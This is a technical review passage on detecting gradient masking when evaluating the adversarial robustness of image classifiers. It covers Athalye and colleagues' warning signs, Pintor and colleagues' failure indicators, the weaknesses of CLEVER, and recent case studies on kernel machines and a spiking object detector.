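A black-box attack that beats a white-box one suggests that the gradient is zero or points the wrong way. A weak black-box attack won't reveal this problem, and Square Attack was weak on the random ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues. A black-box attack can also do better on a network that is largely robust. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack left accuracy two percentage points lower than APGD did, but accuracy was still above 88%.

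An attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed, because it can replace the image with one from another class. If it still fails, the search is faulty, perhaps because the gradient is zero or the attack is stuck at a local optimum. In the table, this failure appears only for adversarial interpolation, so the test misses Feature Scattering. The test can also give a false alarm, because a search may fail far from the image even if it worked within the normal budget.

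Random sampling is a very weak attack, so if it succeeds where a gradient attack finds nothing, that is strong evidence that the gradient attack has failed. The exception is a randomised model, which may misclassify even the unmodified image if an evaluator queries it 100,000 times. If sampling finds nothing, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because random changes to thousands of pixel values mostly cancel out. For example, if the loss is linear and equally steep in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values, the best of 100,000 random points within the budget raises the loss by less than 5% as much as one FGSM step.

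The fifth sign works because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If the attack doesn't succeed more often with the larger budget, it is probably stuck or has no usable gradient. In the table, this sign best identifies the two inflated figures. Doubling the budget reduced accuracy under PGD by 26 points on the network by Wu and colleagues, but by only 6 on Feature Scattering and 3.5 on adversarial interpolation. The sign can be a false alarm if the attack's steps are too few or too short to use the larger budget, or if accuracy is already close to zero.

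### When the warning signs stay silent

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) identified a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported none of the five signs.

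Popovic and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, adding the noise seemed to make the network more robust, raising its accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. But when the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, about 6 points lower than without it. The noise probably weakened both one-step and iterative attacks, which would leave their ranking unchanged. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, though they warn that even this may miss some cases.

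Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. If the attack cannot find these examples, it is too weak for the network. Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and the attack passed only 60% of the time. Passing every time would not have proved the attack adequate, since the new last layer may be easier to attack than the original one.

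### Six indicators of attack failure

The warning signs come from comparing the final results of different attacks. Pintor and colleagues also examine what happens during a single attack. They define six ways an attack can fail, and give each a fix and an indicator that a program can compute.

| Failure | The indicator fires if | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is exactly zero or the software returns an error | BPDA, or logits in place of the softmax |
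| Noisy gradient | $V \ge 10\%$ | EOT, or averaging over noise added to the image |
| Wrong image returned | The final image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image |
| Unfinished search | $D \ge 1\%$ | More steps or larger ones |
| Part of the defence ignored | The image fools the attacker's substitute model but not the real one | An attack that takes every part into account |
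| Bad local optimum | An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails | A different loss |

The second indicator measures how much the loss changes very close to the image:

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

$L_0$ is the loss at the image, and $L_1, \dots, L_s$ are the losses at 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001. $V$ averaged 0.41 for k-winners-take-all and 1 for a defence that randomly transforms its input, but below 0.04 for the other models, so the exact threshold made no difference in these tests.

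The fourth indicator uses $\hat L_j$, the best loss found in the first $j$ of $n$ steps:

$$D = \frac{|\hat L_n - \hat L_{n-k}|}{\max_j \hat L_j - \min_j \hat L_j}, \qquad k = 10 .$$

Pintor and colleagues write the attack as minimising its loss. If the best loss falls from 5 to 1 over the whole run and from 1.1 to 1 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 2.5% of the decrease. $D$ is therefore 2.5%, which shows that the attack needs more steps. But $D$ is zero for an attack that cycles around a poor optimum, so the indicator misses this failure.

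The third failure is a programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most widely used Python libraries for these attacks. All four returned the last image even when only an earlier one was adversarial.

An evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, and the next three after it. If the attack still fails for no identified reason, the evaluator checks for a bad local optimum. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that their fix for a bad optimum is hard to automate. Momentum is not among their six fixes.

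### What the indicators found

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on 100 images per model. The table gives robust accuracy for seven defences under the original attack, two versions of APGD and the repaired attack.

| Defence | Failures found in the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Missing gradient, local optimum | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
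| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradient, wrong image, unfinished search, local optimum | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradient, wrong image, unfinished search | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Unfinished search, local optimum | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearby predictions | Unfinished search, local optimum | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a masking layer | Part of the defence ignored | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
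| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search, local optimum | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

APGD includes momentum and sets its own step size, but it still gave badly misleading results on several defences. With cross-entropy, it left the distilled network with 99% accuracy, slightly more than the original attack did. Changing only the loss reduced this to 0%. On the diverse ensemble, where the original attack had taken only ten steps, APGD worked with either loss.

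Deep neural rejection is a defence that has an extra class for suspicious inputs. The DLR loss failed on it because the defence's scores become nearly equal far from the training data.

Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because other researchers had already shown that the evaluations of those defences were wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known failures. No indicator fired on two control models, an undefended network with 0% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%, but two controls reveal little about how often the indicators give false alarms.

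### The alarm on six well-regarded models

Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six well-regarded CIFAR-10 models, five of them from RobustBench. For each model, the local-optimum indicator fired on between two and ten of the ten images they checked. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

For most of the six, that conclusion seems too strong. A search that fails with an unlimited perturbation budget may still work within 8/255. APGD's first steps are as large as the budget, so with no limit they can push pixels straight to black or white. This may take the search into flat regions that it would never reach with a small budget.

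Gomes also tested published models from Carmon, Wu, Sehwag and their colleagues, three of the groups whose models had triggered the alarm. Plain PGD with no limit on the perturbation reduced all three models to 0% accuracy. With a limit of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 57.0%, 57.0% and 54.5%. The lower of Pintor and colleagues' two APGD figures for each model was 55%, 59% and 57%, within 2.5 points of the AutoAttack result. Pintor and colleagues used only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so there is no sign of a large overestimate.

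The sixth model, by Stutz and colleagues, is a more serious case. The indicator fired on all ten images, and the model kept 90% accuracy against both versions of APGD. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at this budget had 75.28% in July 2026, so the sixth model's true robust accuracy is very unlikely to be 90%. For the other five models, the lower of the two APGD accuracies was between 47% and 64%, which is unremarkable for that leaderboard.

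### Measuring the gradient and the path

Most of these checks give a yes or no answer, while Gomes wanted to measure how strongly a network masks its gradients. The two best measures were the cosine similarity between the changes made by FGSM and PGD, and the similarity between PGD's successive perturbations. Low values mean, respectively, that the first gradient is a poor guide and that PGD keeps changing direction.

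At 8/255, the similarity between FGSM and PGD was 0.72 for the network by Wu and colleagues, 0.48 for Feature Scattering and 0.45 for adversarial interpolation. It was 0.07 for the network trained on FGSM and 0.06 for the undefended ResNet-18. PGD correctly measured 0% accuracy on these last two networks, but it overestimated the accuracy of Feature Scattering and adversarial interpolation by about 30 percentage points. A low similarity is therefore a reason not to rely on FGSM, but it doesn't show whether PGD is wrong.

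Another measure, the linearisation error, compares a logit after a perturbation with the value predicted from its slope at the original image. It was 2.0 for Feature Scattering and 3.0 for adversarial interpolation, but at most 0.7 for the other nine published defences. The undefended network scored 3.9, so a network's error must also be compared with a robust network's. Gomes adds that the scores depend on the architecture.

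Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. At an attack budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, yet their average loss curves looked much alike. Durgule concluded that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is.

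However, those curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks had similar accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves are expected. The results for gradient direction are more informative, because they show that steady gradients are not a measure of robustness. Early in the attack, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second, although the two were about equally robust at that budget.

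Durgule found that the step at which each image first fooled the network separated the models most clearly. This measure partly overlaps with robust accuracy, because it includes the images that never fool the network. It is still useful to an evaluator, because if many images first fool the network in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably find more adversarial examples.

### Scores computed without an attack

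An evaluator might hope to avoid these problems by using CLEVER, a score by Weng and colleagues that estimates, without running an attack, how large a change must be to fool a classifier. If the gap between two outputs is $m$ and cannot change by more than $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the attacker must move the image by at least $m/\lambda$. CLEVER estimates $\lambda$ from the lengths of gradients at random points around the image.

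Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that masking can mislead this score too. Take an undefended network and first pass each pixel value through a staircase function:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255} .$$

Rounding each input value up to one of the usual brightness levels hardly affects the network's answers, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore estimates $\lambda$ as zero and rates the vulnerable network as extremely robust.

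CLEVER's theory does not allow functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps cover a billionth of each step, the chance that at least one of a random CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values falls on a ramp is about 3 in a million, so CLEVER would almost certainly still miss them. Rounding on a computer can have the same effect when parts of a network saturate, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

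*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer score, Structural Gradient Alignment. It compares the edges in an image with the edges in a map of the loss gradient, on the hypothesis that robust models are most sensitive where the image has visible structure. Using ten unlabelled images per model, the score ranked 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as attacks did, compared with about 50% for guessing.

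A staircase's zero gradient produces an empty edge map. Dice, one of the score's two similarity measures, is then zero, which would make the model look weak rather than robust. The other measure, SSIM, compares small windows and treats two empty windows as identical, so a model with no gradient could still raise its score wherever the image has no edges.

A greater risk is that a model's gradients look meaningful even though the model isn't robust, as with Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net as an earlier defence with the same problem. Gradients that align with the image are therefore not enough to show that a model is robust.

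Wang and colleagues ranked a group of 14 classifiers with both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack, and the two attacks agreed on the order of 88 of the 91 pairs (96.70%). Masking that misled PGD can therefore have changed few of these rankings, so the agreement figures don't show how well the score that Wang and colleagues propose handles masking.

### Kernel machines and a spiking detector

Two studies from 2026 used these checks on less common kinds of model. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, studied classifiers that compare an input with every training example:

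$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i),$$

where the kernel $K$ measures similarity. They found that these models were often more robust than ordinary neural networks, and ran SPSA to check that masking had not caused the result.

SPSA was weaker than the white-box attacks on most models, as expected. But it lowered accuracy substantially further than they did on a group of classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random waves, so Yadav and colleagues advise against taking the white-box figures for those classifiers at face value. They suggest that the cause is the distribution of the waves, which includes some very high frequencies. These would add fine ripples to the loss, which mislead SPSA less than they mislead an attack that uses the exact gradient.

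The check is reassuring but incomplete for the other models. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one kernel classifier kept 73.4% accuracy at a budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained neural network. But PGD, APGD and SPSA all used the cross-entropy loss, so the warning sign would not have appeared if that loss had become flat. Rerunning APGD with a logit-based loss would test whether this happened.

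In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a network that finds objects in photographs using artificial neurons that either fire or stay silent. Its accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.528 before the attack. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced it to 0.042, while 100 steps of APGD, a stronger attack, reduced it only to 0.056. This resembles the first warning sign, but the difference of 0.014 is small, since the score varied by up to 0.03 between runs even without an attack.

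The attacks were also designed to lower the network's total confidence in its detections, not its accuracy. APGD did this much better than PGD, removing 89.0% of detections compared with 29.0%. Kang and Baek cite the steady rise in removed detections with more steps as evidence that the gradients are informative. They also report that transfer attacks had no effect, and that adding a term aimed at the neurons' internal state made PGD slightly stronger. The failed transfer attacks are weaker evidence, as they were for k-winners-take-all.

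Their ten-step PGD attack removed 75.4% of detections at 2/255 and 72.2% at 4/255, but only 29.0% at 8/255. This is the fifth warning sign, and it suggests that the search at 8/255 was poor. Kang and Baek argue that ten steps were enough, because the network still lost more accuracy than detections after 100 steps. But the gap between the two drops shrank from 63.0 points at ten steps to 5.6 at 100, so much of the unusual behaviour came from stopping early. They did not run the full AutoAttack suite or any attack that queries the model, so masking may still account for part of the rest.
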